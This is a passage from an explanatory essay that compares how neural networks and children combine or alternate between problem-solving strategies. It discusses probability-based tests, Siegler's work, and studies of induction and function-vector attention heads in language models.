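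Singh and colleagues' results are compatible with both blending and alternation. At one checkpoint, the network gave the copied label on half of the swapped-label tests. It might have given the two labels nearly equal probabilities every time, or strongly favored the copied label on half of the sequences and the stored label on the rest. Percentages pooled across many children are ambiguous in the same way, and the solution is again to look at single trials. If the network blends, the probability of the copied label should usually be near 50%, whereas alternation should produce probabilities clustered near 0% and 100%.

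Even a confident answer could come from a blend of both mechanisms, because networks convert scores into probabilities in a way that magnifies differences. If copying adds 8 points to one label and stored knowledge adds 4 to the other, the first label gets a probability of 98%. To detect this, researchers would also have to disable one mechanism at a time on the same sequence. If disabling the losing mechanism changes the scores, both were active, which would resemble a gesture–speech mismatch more than a switch between trials.

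A task with numerical answers would allow a simpler test of whether a network blends strategies or alternates between them. Suppose that memorising gives 2, generalising gives 4, and the two have equal weight. A network that blends them would answer 3, while one that alternates would answer 2 on some problems and 4 on others. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula assumes blending, and on average it accounted for 97% of the variation in networks' answers on such a task. But one strategy dominated at most checkpoints, and there blending and alternating predict nearly the same answers. Answers near the crossover, where the two strategies have similar weight, would better distinguish blending from alternating.

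These networks also give the same probabilities whenever they receive the same sequence, whereas children often change strategy when they get the same addition problem twice. A chatbot's answers can still vary, because the program that runs it usually draws each token at random according to those probabilities. Researchers could give a chatbot the same problem many times and classify its written working, as Siegler classified children's explanations, although the working may not show how the model got the answer.

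The evidence that networks choose algorithms adaptively is mixed. Park and colleagues found that the dominant algorithm could change with sequence length, so the balance depends partly on the problem. But Wurgaft and colleagues' weights depend only on the amount of training and the set of tasks. By contrast, Siegler's simulations also record how well each strategy works on each problem. Researchers could look for something similar in a network by fitting the weights separately to sequences that suit different algorithms, then checking whether each algorithm gets more weight where it predicts better.

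Networks resemble children least in how they discover new strategies. Shrager and Siegler's simulation inspects and rewrites its own procedures, which ordinary network training does not do, though it can put existing parts of a network to new uses. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), for example, all the attention heads first learned the most useful pattern, and then some of them specialised in other patterns.

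### From small networks to language models

Most of these results come from tasks with two to four known strategies, each able to solve the task alone. Varma and colleagues point out that predicting ordinary text takes many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, which probably differ widely in speed and efficiency. Sharp competition between two mechanisms may therefore be less common in language models. Park and colleagues' weights would also be hard to fit to ordinary text, because researchers must first specify every candidate algorithm.

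In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) looked for a similar succession in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which compactly represent the task illustrated by the examples in a prompt. Both kinds were present in the finished models. During training, many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction.

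Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Their results also show that findings from small networks may not hold in larger ones. In the smallest model, disabling induction heads or function-vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks with examples by similar amounts. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads while sparing the main function-vector heads reduced accuracy no more than disabling heads at random.
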